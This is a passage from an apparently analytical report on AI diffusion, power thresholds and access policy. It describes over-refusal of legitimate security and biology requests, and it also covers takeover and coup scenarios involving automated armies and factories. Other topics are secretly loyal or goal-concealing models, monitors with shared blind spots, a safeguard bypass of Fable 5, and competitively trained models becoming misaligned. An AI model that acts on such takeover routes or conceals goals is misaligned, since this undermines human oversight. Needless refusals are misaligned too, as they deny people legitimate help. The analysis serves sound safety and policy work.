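Here r is the growth in the efficiency of algorithms for each unit of growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The term c measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5 from the relationship between the computing power used in training and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many tests. The last term, e, is the extra research effort from one more point on the index. It must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

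A rough estimate of the actual figure is a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes r × e × c about 0.6. At that level, progress would gradually slow if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

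The 9% estimate could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's survey answers were very likely too high, and the survey was about Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they use. But the figure is an average since early 2025, and they believe the effect has been growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. So the estimate is a reason to doubt that progress was already sustaining itself, but it doesn't rule out that happening in the near future.

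A lead can also compound without any such acceleration, as in the example of 10% and 7%, where both developers improve at a constant rate and the gap still grows. The leader only needs some lasting reason to improve faster, such as more chips, more money or better researchers. Access to the same AI model would not remove those differences. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. A follower with an equally good AI researcher but a tenth of the chips could run far fewer experiments.

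Some obstacles would slow the leader more than the follower. If an algorithm already works at 50% of its maximum efficiency, nobody can do more than double its efficiency, and the follower can catch up while the leader looks for something else to improve. Progress might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, before messier work. In that case, a developer could be far ahead in AI research without being far ahead in persuasion or military planning.

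So far, followers have kept up fairly well. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and Moonshot seems to have matched GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the computation. But these comparisons cover only the models that leading companies have released. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power if progress accelerated, though they do not measure this effect.

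### Business, political and military strategy

Strategy is mostly about opponents, so a good planner should lose much of its advantage when rivals have one too. Suppose a small company has half its competitor's resources, but an AI planner makes each pound it spends twice as effective. The two companies are then equally strong, and in the ratio form each wins half the time. If the competitor gets the same planner, the small company is again half as strong as its competitor, and with m at 2 its chance of winning falls to 20%, even though its planner is as good as before.

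This reasoning may not hold outside the formula. A company that wins a market early may keep its customers after competitors have bought the same software, and an army that wins a war doesn't have to fight it again when the losers' planning improves. Rivals can also use better planning to avoid damaging conflicts, in which case both gain. And a planner may depend on secret information, which doesn't spread with the model.

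Evidence about such contests is thin. *Polarization by Design* (2025) offers a theoretical model of political leaders who can pay to change public opinion, which AI makes cheaper. An evenly divided public is cheap to win over, but a rival with the same tool can easily win it back. Leaders who expect such a rival can therefore have a reason to avoid polarising the public, although other parts of the model favour polarisation. The model suggests that spreading a skill can change what people use it for as well as who wins, but it includes no data on how real politicians would behave.

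El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for customers, votes and attention on social media. As the models became better at winning, they also became more misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developers would not want. This happened even when the models were instructed to remain truthful. If every competitor trains its models this way, their advantages over one another might cancel out while the public receives more dishonest messages. The experiment shows how the models change, but not how much of an advantage remains once all sides use them.

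Military strategy is harder still to study. Wars are rare, armies keep their plans secret, and researchers can't replay a war with different planners as they can a board game. War games could provide some evidence, but their designers have to decide in advance how each move would turn out. For now, the belief that military planning loses its advantage as it spreads is based mainly on reasoning about how contests work, with little measurement to support it.

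### The skills compared

The table starts with the skills whose advantage seems to shrink most as they spread. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured the same thing for all five.

| Skill | How far diffusion erodes the advantage | What researchers have measured | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Mostly, where rivals reach the same people; much less in private | AI models moved political views more than expert humans did; later corrections reversed AI persuasion towards conspiracy theories | Equally good AI persuaders would cancel each other out in politics |
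| Business, political and military strategy | Probably a lot, though an early win may last | Models trained to win customers and votes became more misaligned | With equal planners, the side with more resources usually wins |
| Hacking | A lot for well-maintained targets; little for neglected ones | AI finds flaws much faster than open-source maintainers repair them | Defenders gain in the end if they find and repair nearly every flaw |
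| AI research | Partly, while followers can copy; otherwise the lead may grow | Open-weight models trail closed ones by months; a rough estimate puts AI's contribution to its own progress below the self-sustaining level | A small technical lead could become a large lead in power |
| Biological weapons work | Hardly at all | Mid-2025 models gave novices no detectable advantage in completing the core tasks | Countermeasures would wait on trials, manufacture and distribution even if defenders knew as much as attackers |

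## How the spread of AI can lower the threshold

As AI spreads, rivals and defenders gain the skills an attacker has, but factories, hospitals and armies also hand work over to AI. This changes what an intruder can gain by breaking in and how well people could resist. These changes can lower the power threshold for some purposes even while defences improve.

### Machines that need no workers

Someone who breaks into a factory's computers can usually stop production. Making the factory produce something else is harder, because workers have to move materials and adjust machines, and they may ask questions. An AI system could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them, but each of these takes skill and could expose the system. Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories, weapons and power grids to be much easier for such a system to control. General-purpose robots and flexible manufacturing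 seem especially important to him, because they would give the system many more options for what to build.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes a similar argument about armies. Today a coup needs soldiers who will cooperate, and in established democracies they rarely do. If drones and robots fully replaced soldiers, whoever controlled their software would control the army. A partly automated army might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

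An attacker would still have to take over many military systems at once. If it has a 50% chance of taking over each of ten systems, and they fail independently, its chance of taking over all ten is about 0.1%. But if all ten contain the same flaw, that chance could be 50%. Forethought thinks shared flaws are plausible because one leading company's AI might design most of an army's systems and reuse the same software.

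People can still keep control when work is automated. An army can buy from several suppliers, require several officials to approve an order, and use AI to find flaws in its systems before deploying them. A factory can require someone on site to confirm a change of product. These measures restore a human check, but they take time, and Forethought expects military competition to encourage rushed deployment. Carlsmith points out that manufacturing can need a lot of equipment, which is hard to hide. Secrecy would be easier without human workers to report what they saw.

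### Losing the ability to manage without AI

A hospital whose staff can work on paper for a week can refuse to pay an intruder who locks its records. If the staff have forgotten how to work on paper, the same intrusion gives the intruder more power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how such dependence could build up across a whole economy. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies would need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody could remove it from essential infrastructure without risking a collapse, and people would have lost the skills they needed to take back control.

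The loss of human skills can start before AI can do the work, when people and companies spend less on developing skills they expect AI to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Fewer people then have those skills, which makes AI more necessary.

Experiments provide some evidence that using AI can weaken people's unaided performance, at least briefly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, these participants solved 57%, against 74% for those who never had the assistant. The researchers had excluded people who did badly earlier on, and AI help may have kept some weaker participants from being excluded. They corrected this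 in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the two groups may explain the gap. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues warn against generalising to all tasks.

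Evidence that using AI causes a lasting loss of skill is weak so far, although few people have relied on capable AI for long. A randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI harmed people's performance just after they lost access to it, and less educated participants did slightly better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after the change differed, and two related measures did not fall significantly.

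People working with AI can be much better defenders than people working alone, but they may lose the skill to defend without it. Suppose a security team has a strength of 10 by itself, and an attacker needs three times the defence's strength for a 90% chance of success, so the threshold is 30. With AI, the team's strength rises to 25 and the threshold to 75. After some years, lack of practice has reduced the team's strength without AI to 6. The threshold is still 75 for most attackers, but it is 18 for one that can first disable or corrupt the team's AI. Regular practice without AI would reduce this danger.

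Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is that people could lose influence even without an attacker. Companies and governments have to take account of people partly because they depend on their work, spending and taxes. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, strikes would lose their force, and a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

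In this case, AI systems would gain influence once organisations preferred them to human workers and managers. Becoming the preferred option may take much less skill than seizing the same influence against resistance. The contest formulas don't describe this case, because nobody is fighting over the influence.

Governments could respond by redistributing income or giving people shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich this way but think they could still lose their say over what the economy does. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this assumption in several of them. If progress stopped before AI could replace most kinds of work, people would probably keep much of their bargaining power.

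### Rival systems that make the same mistakes

Many hopes for safety depend on AI systems watching one another. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of attacks. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three miss about 5% of attacks, and adding more monitors with that blind spot hardly helps.

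Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, which would make it a less reliable monitor.

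Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may have nothing to do with how developers trained the models. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair of models from 0 (no more shared errors than chance would produce) to 1.

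Tieman and Markou also measured how similar the models' writing was, using a program that compresses text by finding repeated patterns. The most similar pairs had an average shared-error score of 0.167, and the least similar had 0.086. Choosing models that differ may therefore remove about half of the excess shared error, but they did not test whether doing so makes a group of models more reliable.

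The same problem appears in forecasting and programming:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Taking the majority result of five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With five programs from the same model, the figure was 24%.

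In the programming study, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. But Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests the programs failed, while Kim and colleagues counted how often models gave the same wrong answer. It remains unclear whether stronger models will be better checks on one another. None of these experiments included an attacker searching for shared blind spots, who could make shared mistakes more harmful than they were in these tests.

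Developers might be able to reduce the problem by training models to fail in different ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how to limit the errors that accurate models share.

People could lose power even if AI systems kept one another in check. Carlsmith compares the position people could end up in to that of chimpanzees today, who have no power over what humans do even though no single person or institution rules the world. He thinks people would be in a precarious position if nearly all the most capable AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways and those systems controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. The systems could compete with one another and still leave people without power, or some might cooperate against people despite having different goals.

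Neither condition is inevitable. Early failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Carlsmith points out that accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in some countries, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But he warns that safer systems may be more expensive or less capable, so cautious developers could fall behind careless ones.

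### Cheap copies

A human expert takes years to train, but anyone with enough computer chips can run another copy of an AI model. Forethought roughly estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. An attacker that needs only one success benefits from each additional independent attempt. Carlsmith adds that copies may share information far better than human groups do. A run in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $16,800.

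Attempts by copies of the same model may not be independent. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attacks on computer networks. If the attempts are independent, 20 attempts on one network would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. But if the model can always enter 20% of networks and never the others, repeated attempts on the same network don't raise the chance of success.

In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview got through the weakly defended network in some attempts but not others, so trying again would help. On the harder network, the older model always failed and the newer ones always succeeded, so a better model may be more useful against strong defences than many copies of a weaker one.

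Copies of an AI system also help an attacker more when it can move on to other targets than when it has to keep attacking one. Repeated attempts on a single network give its defenders more chances to notice the attack, and defenders can run copies too. The side with more chips can run more copies, which should favour large companies over most criminals. That advantage would not help against a company that misused its own chips, or an AI system that gained control of them.

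### Unequal access at the top

Even when everyone can use the same public model, a few people may have a better one. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and their employees can use versions with few of the restrictions that customers face. Forethought expects access to become more unequal, both between companies and within them.

The paper expects rising costs to drive out competing companies, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The first company to automate AI research might also gain a large lead, and a government might merge several projects into one for security reasons. Within the leading project, managers might deny most employees access to the AI's dangerous skills, while a chief executive or head of state demands an exemption. AI could also replace the researchers who now need that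 access to do their jobs.

Even a short delay before public release could matter if progress became very fast. If capability doubled every month, a six-month delay would make the insiders' models 64 times as capable as the public's. A small group with such a lead in hacking, planning and weapons design might overthrow a government that other groups could have protected with the same tools. The spread of AI through the army and civil service would make this easier, because the group would need fewer people to cooperate.

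Access can be unequal even when everybody uses the same model. Forethought describes a chief executive who orders AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. The model would help that person fully, do worse work for everyone else, and pass the loyalty on to the models it helped build. Researchers have trained models that conceal their goals, but Forethought believed in 2025 that it would still be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing.

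Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best released closed ones so far, which is one reason to doubt that exclusive access would last. A government could also buy AI from several companies and ensure that no single person can command enough military AI for a coup. Forethought recommends both, along with independent audits for secret loyalties and sharing strategic capabilities with auditors and legislators.

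A powerful leader might remove these protections. But doing so could alert others, and Forethought thinks many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Its argument relies on reasoning and invented scenarios about systems far more capable than those of 2025, so it is better evidence of how a coup could happen than of how likely one is. Coups in general are not rare, though. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

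### When the threshold rises and when it falls

The same changes can raise the threshold for one degree of power and lower it for another. Suppose an AI needs a skill level of 30 to break into a factory's network and stop production, but 100 to control what the factory makes, because it must also manipulate the staff. The factory then replaces its staff with robots and doubles the strength of its network security. Stopping production now takes a skill level of 60, up from 30. Controlling what the factory makes also takes 60, down from 100, because there are no staff left to manipulate.

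The threshold for taking over the factory would have risen if its owner had kept an independent human approval that the intruder could not bypass. More generally, the spread of AI should raise the threshold on balance under these conditions:

- Defenders put new capabilities to use about as quickly as attackers do.
- Important systems need approval from several people, and their operators can manage for a while without AI.
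- The AI systems that check one another have different weaknesses, and enough of them do what people intend.
- Independent overseers get capabilities close to those of the people they oversee.

The threshold is likely to fall where organisations automate faster than they secure their systems, or where one flaw can compromise many systems or one person can control them. Good defences in one area may not make up for a weakness in another. Repairing software quickly, for example, would not stop a head of state who lawfully commanded an army of obedient robots.

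Neglected networks and shared software flaws already help attackers, but Forethought judged in 2025 that armies did not yet use enough autonomous systems for hacking alone to make a coup possible. The threshold for the most extreme kinds of power could therefore rise for some years as defences improve, then fall as machines take over work that now needs people's consent.

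## What withholding a skill does to the threshold, and what it costs

A developer that withholds a skill from everyone also withholds it from defenders. If nobody may use a model that finds software flaws, hospitals and software makers can't use it to find and repair their own. Their defences don't improve, so the power threshold stays low. The restriction may keep the skill from most criminals, but a criminal who steals the model or builds a similar one will face weaker defences than if everyone had been using the model for a year.

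In the earlier example of the ratio form, doubling the defence cut an attacker's chance of winning from 90% to 69%. If a restriction keeps defenders from making that improvement, the chance stays at 90%. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for AI developers on giving defenders access to hacking skills, calls this danger an "offensive overhang".

The same problem arises if the attacker is an AI system. Suppose every developer keeps hacking skills out of its models, and one model acquires them anyway while doing other work. No defender would have been able to practise against those skills.

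The strength of this feedback depends on how much defenders would have gained from the skill. Defenders against hacking would have gained a lot, at least where they could install the patches. An election campaign that broke a ban on persuasive AI would keep AI's full advantage over human persuaders, because no rival could respond with an equally good model. The feedback is weak for biological weapons, because the main countermeasures hardly depend on knowing how to make a virus.

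### Withheld from all, defenders first, or open to everyone

We can use Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws to roughly compare three ways to handle a new skill. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a new AI model independently finds 50 of them for the attacker and 50 for the defender. The table shows how many usable flaws an attacker can expect to find.

| Design | Who has the skill | Usable flaws per attacker |
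|---|---|---|
| Withheld from all | Only those who break the restriction | 50 |
| Defenders first | Defenders at once, attackers some months later | 30, if users have installed 80% of the repairs by then |
| Open release | Everyone at once | 50 on the first day, falling to 25 if users install every repair |

The number of attackers differs too. Withholding leaves a few attackers who can each do a lot of damage, while open release creates many on the first day, when each can do just as much. Giving defenders a head start looks best here only because of the assumption about repairs. If users had installed only 12% of the repairs, which is the share of Glasswing's open-source reports with a known repair, each attacker would still find 47 usable flaws.

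Open release reaches defenders whom no developer would think to select, such as a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used code. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that open-weight models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers can't recall these models. A developer can therefore move from withholding a skill to selected access and then to open release, but it can't go back once it has released the model openly.

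Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. If Ball is right, open release would slow the arrival of both dangerous and useful new skills.

### Choosing the defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* calls the middle option *differential access*, which means shaping who can use an AI system's hacking skills so that defenders gain an advantage. It describes three levels of strictness:

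- *Promote Access* suits lower-risk skills. Developers release them widely and may also pay or help important defenders to adopt them.
- *Manage Access* suits medium-risk skills. Developers check who their customers are and control what each of them can do.
- *Deny by Default* suits the most dangerous skills, such as those that would give many people the attacking power of a state. Only a few carefully vetted defenders get access, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

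To choose between them, a developer assesses what its model can do, decides what it wants to protect, and then considers how important each possible defender is to society and how safely each could use the model. The more capable the model, the more mature a defender must usually be to get it.

This rule is a problem for the town hospital, which is important but may have hardly any security staff. It would be among the last to get a powerful model directly, although its weak defences make it one of the easiest targets. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests ways to protect such organisations without giving them the model. In one scheme, start-ups and established suppliers get early access so they can build security products for critical infrastructure. In another, a government or developer keeps a very capable system to itself and uses it to stage attacks on other organisations to show them their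 weaknesses. The hospital would still have to buy the product or fix the weaknesses.

Two further schemes are for people with more expertise. Under Managed Access, vetted security researchers could use a model to write working attacks on open-source software while the developer monitors them. This needs identity checks and technical controls that may not exist yet, and it may limit how many defenders adopt the skill. Under Deny by Default, a small group of trusted organisations could test new defences together. This is simpler to guard but gives up most of the benefit of wide use.

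Choosing who may defend themselves with the best tools is also a form of power. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access through Project Glasswing, but the US government stopped it. A government with that power could favour its allies or leave out its critics, even if it first acted for good security reasons.

### What refusals cost legitimate users

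In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that no one can reliably quantify the benefits people miss when policies restrict AI. Nobody seems to have published a sound monetary estimate since. Researchers have measured how often models refuse legitimate requests, which at least shows where the losses occur.

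*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of those about reading system logs. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised to do the work, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these claims from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%.

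These figures are dated, and they may be too high because Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals. Since every request was legitimate, the study can't show how many attacks the same caution would have prevented. But it does show that defenders can lose the most help in the work where they most need it. An attacker can avoid the problem by using a model without safeguards, but a hospital's security policy might forbid its staff from doing so.

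In biology the differences between models are larger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests about designing proteins. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target. In one set, the designed protein had to bind to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal can stop an automated research project if each step depends on the one before.

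Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than earlier versions, and no better at catching risky requests. So some refusals block harmless requests without improving safety. The researchers work for a company that develops AI for science, and may notice lost research more readily than prevented harm. Still, *BioTIER* (2026) also argues that models should refuse to provide narrowly chosen dangerous information, rather than refuse broad areas of biology.

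A restriction that covers everyone also takes a skill away from defenders, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong filters and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to trusted defenders. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the defenders. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

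The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the one demonstration of an attack that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that defenders use this level of skill every day. This account comes from a company that was losing business, but if it is accurate, the order withheld a skill that attackers could easily get elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider in such cases controls the skill or only who can use it easily.

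To end the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users usually get a somewhat worse answer rather than none. This kind of withholding therefore hurts users less than one would guess from refusal rates alone.

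### A worked example

The costs and benefits of withholding a skill change with time. Suppose a skill would produce $2 billion a year of value in ordinary use and $6 billion a year of harm. A developer that withholds it prevents the harm for only six months, until an open-weight model with the same skill appears.

| Time withheld | Value lost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
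| 18 months | $3 billion | $3 billion | 0 |
| 2 years | $4 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |

The costs and benefits balance when:

time withheld = lag × yearly harm / yearly value

Here that is 6 × 6 / 2, or 18 months. The developer does best by stopping at six months, though, because each month after that costs about $170 million and avoids nothing.

Whether withholding is worth its cost depends heavily on the lag. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between leading American and Chinese models at two to three months. With a lag of two and a half months, withholding for six months avoids only $1.25 billion of harm for the same $1 billion cost, and the cost equals the harm avoided at seven and a half months. With a lag of seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimate for hacking, the two are equal at 21 months.

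The example also assumes that people who want the skill for ordinary work never switch to the open-weight model. If half of the value moved to that model as soon as it appeared, withholding would cost $1 billion a year from then on and would break even at 30 months. The developer would still gain nothing by waiting beyond the first six months.

### Defences, rivals and harm that nobody can undo

Now suppose that once defenders have the skill, they take six months to build defences that cut the harm from $6 billion a year to $4 billion. Suppose also that a defenders-first release preserves half the skill's ordinary value, and that everyone gets the skill after six months in any case. Over two years, the three designs compare as follows.

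| Design | Harm | Value lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $9 billion | 0 | $9 billion |
| Withheld from all for six months | $7 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Defenders first for six months | $6 billion | $0.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

Withholding from everyone still beats open release, but by $1 billion instead of $2 billion. The feedback accounts for the $1 billion difference, because defenders start work six months later. Giving defenders access first avoids that cost, provided they use the head start. If the defences take two years to build, the total is $12 billion with open release, $10 billion with withholding from everyone and $9.5 billion with defenders first. Most of the benefit of giving defenders access first then comes from making attackers wait.

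Other developers' decisions can matter more than any of this. If a rival releases the same skill to everyone after a month, the first developer's restraint avoids only $0.5 billion of harm, and after three months it has cost more than the harm it avoided. If all the leading developers hold back, makers of open-weight models have nothing to copy and may need a year instead of six months to reproduce the skill. Withholding it for that year would avoid $6 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion. A developer acting alone can't count on the others to hold back, which is one reason to want agreements or laws.

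Some harms are also too large or too permanent to treat as a yearly cost. If the skill added a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would rise by $10 billion a year, and withholding the skill for six months would look well worth its cost. If the chance were 0.01%, the expected harm would rise by only $100 million a year. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations, arguing that insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters.

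One argument for caution doesn't depend on the probability. A developer can release a withheld skill later, but it can't take back a model's published weights. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends that the US government target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms. But waiting can also do permanent harm, for example to a patient who dies before researchers finish a drug the model would have helped them design. And if an open-weight model will bring the same risk of disaster in six months, waiting mostly postpones the risk unless somebody uses the time to reduce it.

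### Nonproliferation or resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, offers some of the strongest support for restriction. It proposes that governments keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, such as terrorists, much as they do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards on the models themselves. They would still use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies, so the plan doesn't withhold skills from everyone. The case for it is strongest where one successful attack could kill a great many people and defenders can't respond in time.

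Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation would fail and that attempting it would do harm. Like Toner, they expect controls to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper, and they add that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If nonproliferation left only a few companies with powerful models, many products would depend on those models, and a single flaw could expose them all. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study safety. Narayanan and Kapoor count making a model "forget" skills that have both harmful and beneficial uses as a nonproliferation measure, so their objection also applies to proposals to limit what AI systems can do.

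They would rely instead on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Early-warning systems, help for defenders who adopt AI and protection for whistleblowers would all contribute. So would competition and open-weight models, which they recommend cautiously. They accept that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they don't expect AI of that kind in the foreseeable future.

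AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, disputes this. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, with results that would overturn most of the essay's assumptions about what AI can't do. If that happened, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and slow improvements to hospitals and power grids might come too late.

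The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, revived the argument by asking what would follow if AI turned out not to be a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They take him to favour extraordinary government action, which they identify by three signs: the government acts on harms it expects but hasn't seen, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these signs an action shows, the stronger its justification should be.

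Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is software security. For years, free automated tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Governments didn't restrict these tools, and defenders used them routinely. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because such tools missed the FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview later found, and most of the flaws Glasswing reported in open-source software have yet to be fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition, in which schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

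They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. This is close to Toner's view of the adaptation buffer. But they oppose relying on restriction as the main defence, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage would then be greater "when the dam eventually breaks", because nobody would have built other defences.

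That conclusion follows only if restriction replaces other defences. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that it may, by drawing money and political attention away from repairing old systems. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect, and a government could in principle restrict a skill and also pay for repairs. Downes, a writer on education and technology who disagrees with the second essay, describes its contrast as one between a single big intervention and many little ones. The little ones need many organisations to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of getting them to act.

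Leicht argues that restrictions need not wear away. AI depends on huge data centres and specialised chips, so a state that controlled them could use the best AI to watch for anyone trying to catch up. In the worked example, a restriction that never failed would save a net $4 billion every year. But Leicht fears that the security agencies would then hold a skill nobody else had. He would spread the power by involving civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. Without such measures, a successful restriction could create the unequal access that Forethought thinks might make a coup possible.

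Much of the dispute is over whether AI is like nuclear weapons, a comparison that AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects. No ingredient of AI is as scarce as enriched uranium. And even the oldest atomic bomb gives its owner enormous power, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how good it is. The second difference holds for hacking if defenders keep improving, because a two-year-old model then finds fewer ways in. It doesn't hold for a model good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus. That model would stay dangerous even as newer models surpassed it, so keeping it out of the wrong hands for even a few extra months would be worth more than the same delay for a hacking tool.

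## How existing rules deal with a changing baseline

A rule on hacking tools has more reason to loosen over time than a rule on models that help people make biological viruses. How a rule responds to the spread of a skill depends largely on its *baseline*, the state of the world used to measure how much danger a model adds. Companies and governments have chosen very different baselines.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. Suppose that by 2028 anyone can download a model that is as good at breaking into weakly defended company networks as Mythos Preview was in 2026. Large companies have improved their defences since 2026, but many small hospitals have not. A developer wants to release another model with the same skill.

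| What the rule measures the model against | Does the rule still cover the new model? |
|---|---|
| A described ability | Yes, unless the description depends on defences that have since improved |
| A world without AI | Yes, if the model adds enough harm compared with that world |
| The tools or progress of a past year | Yes |
| An amount of computing power | Only if training the model took more than the limit |
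| The most advanced models of the day | No |
| What other developers have released | Perhaps, but with weaker safeguards |

### A described ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for hacking capability. A model reaches the *High* level if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches the *Critical* level if, with suitable tools but no human help, it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development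 for a Critical model.

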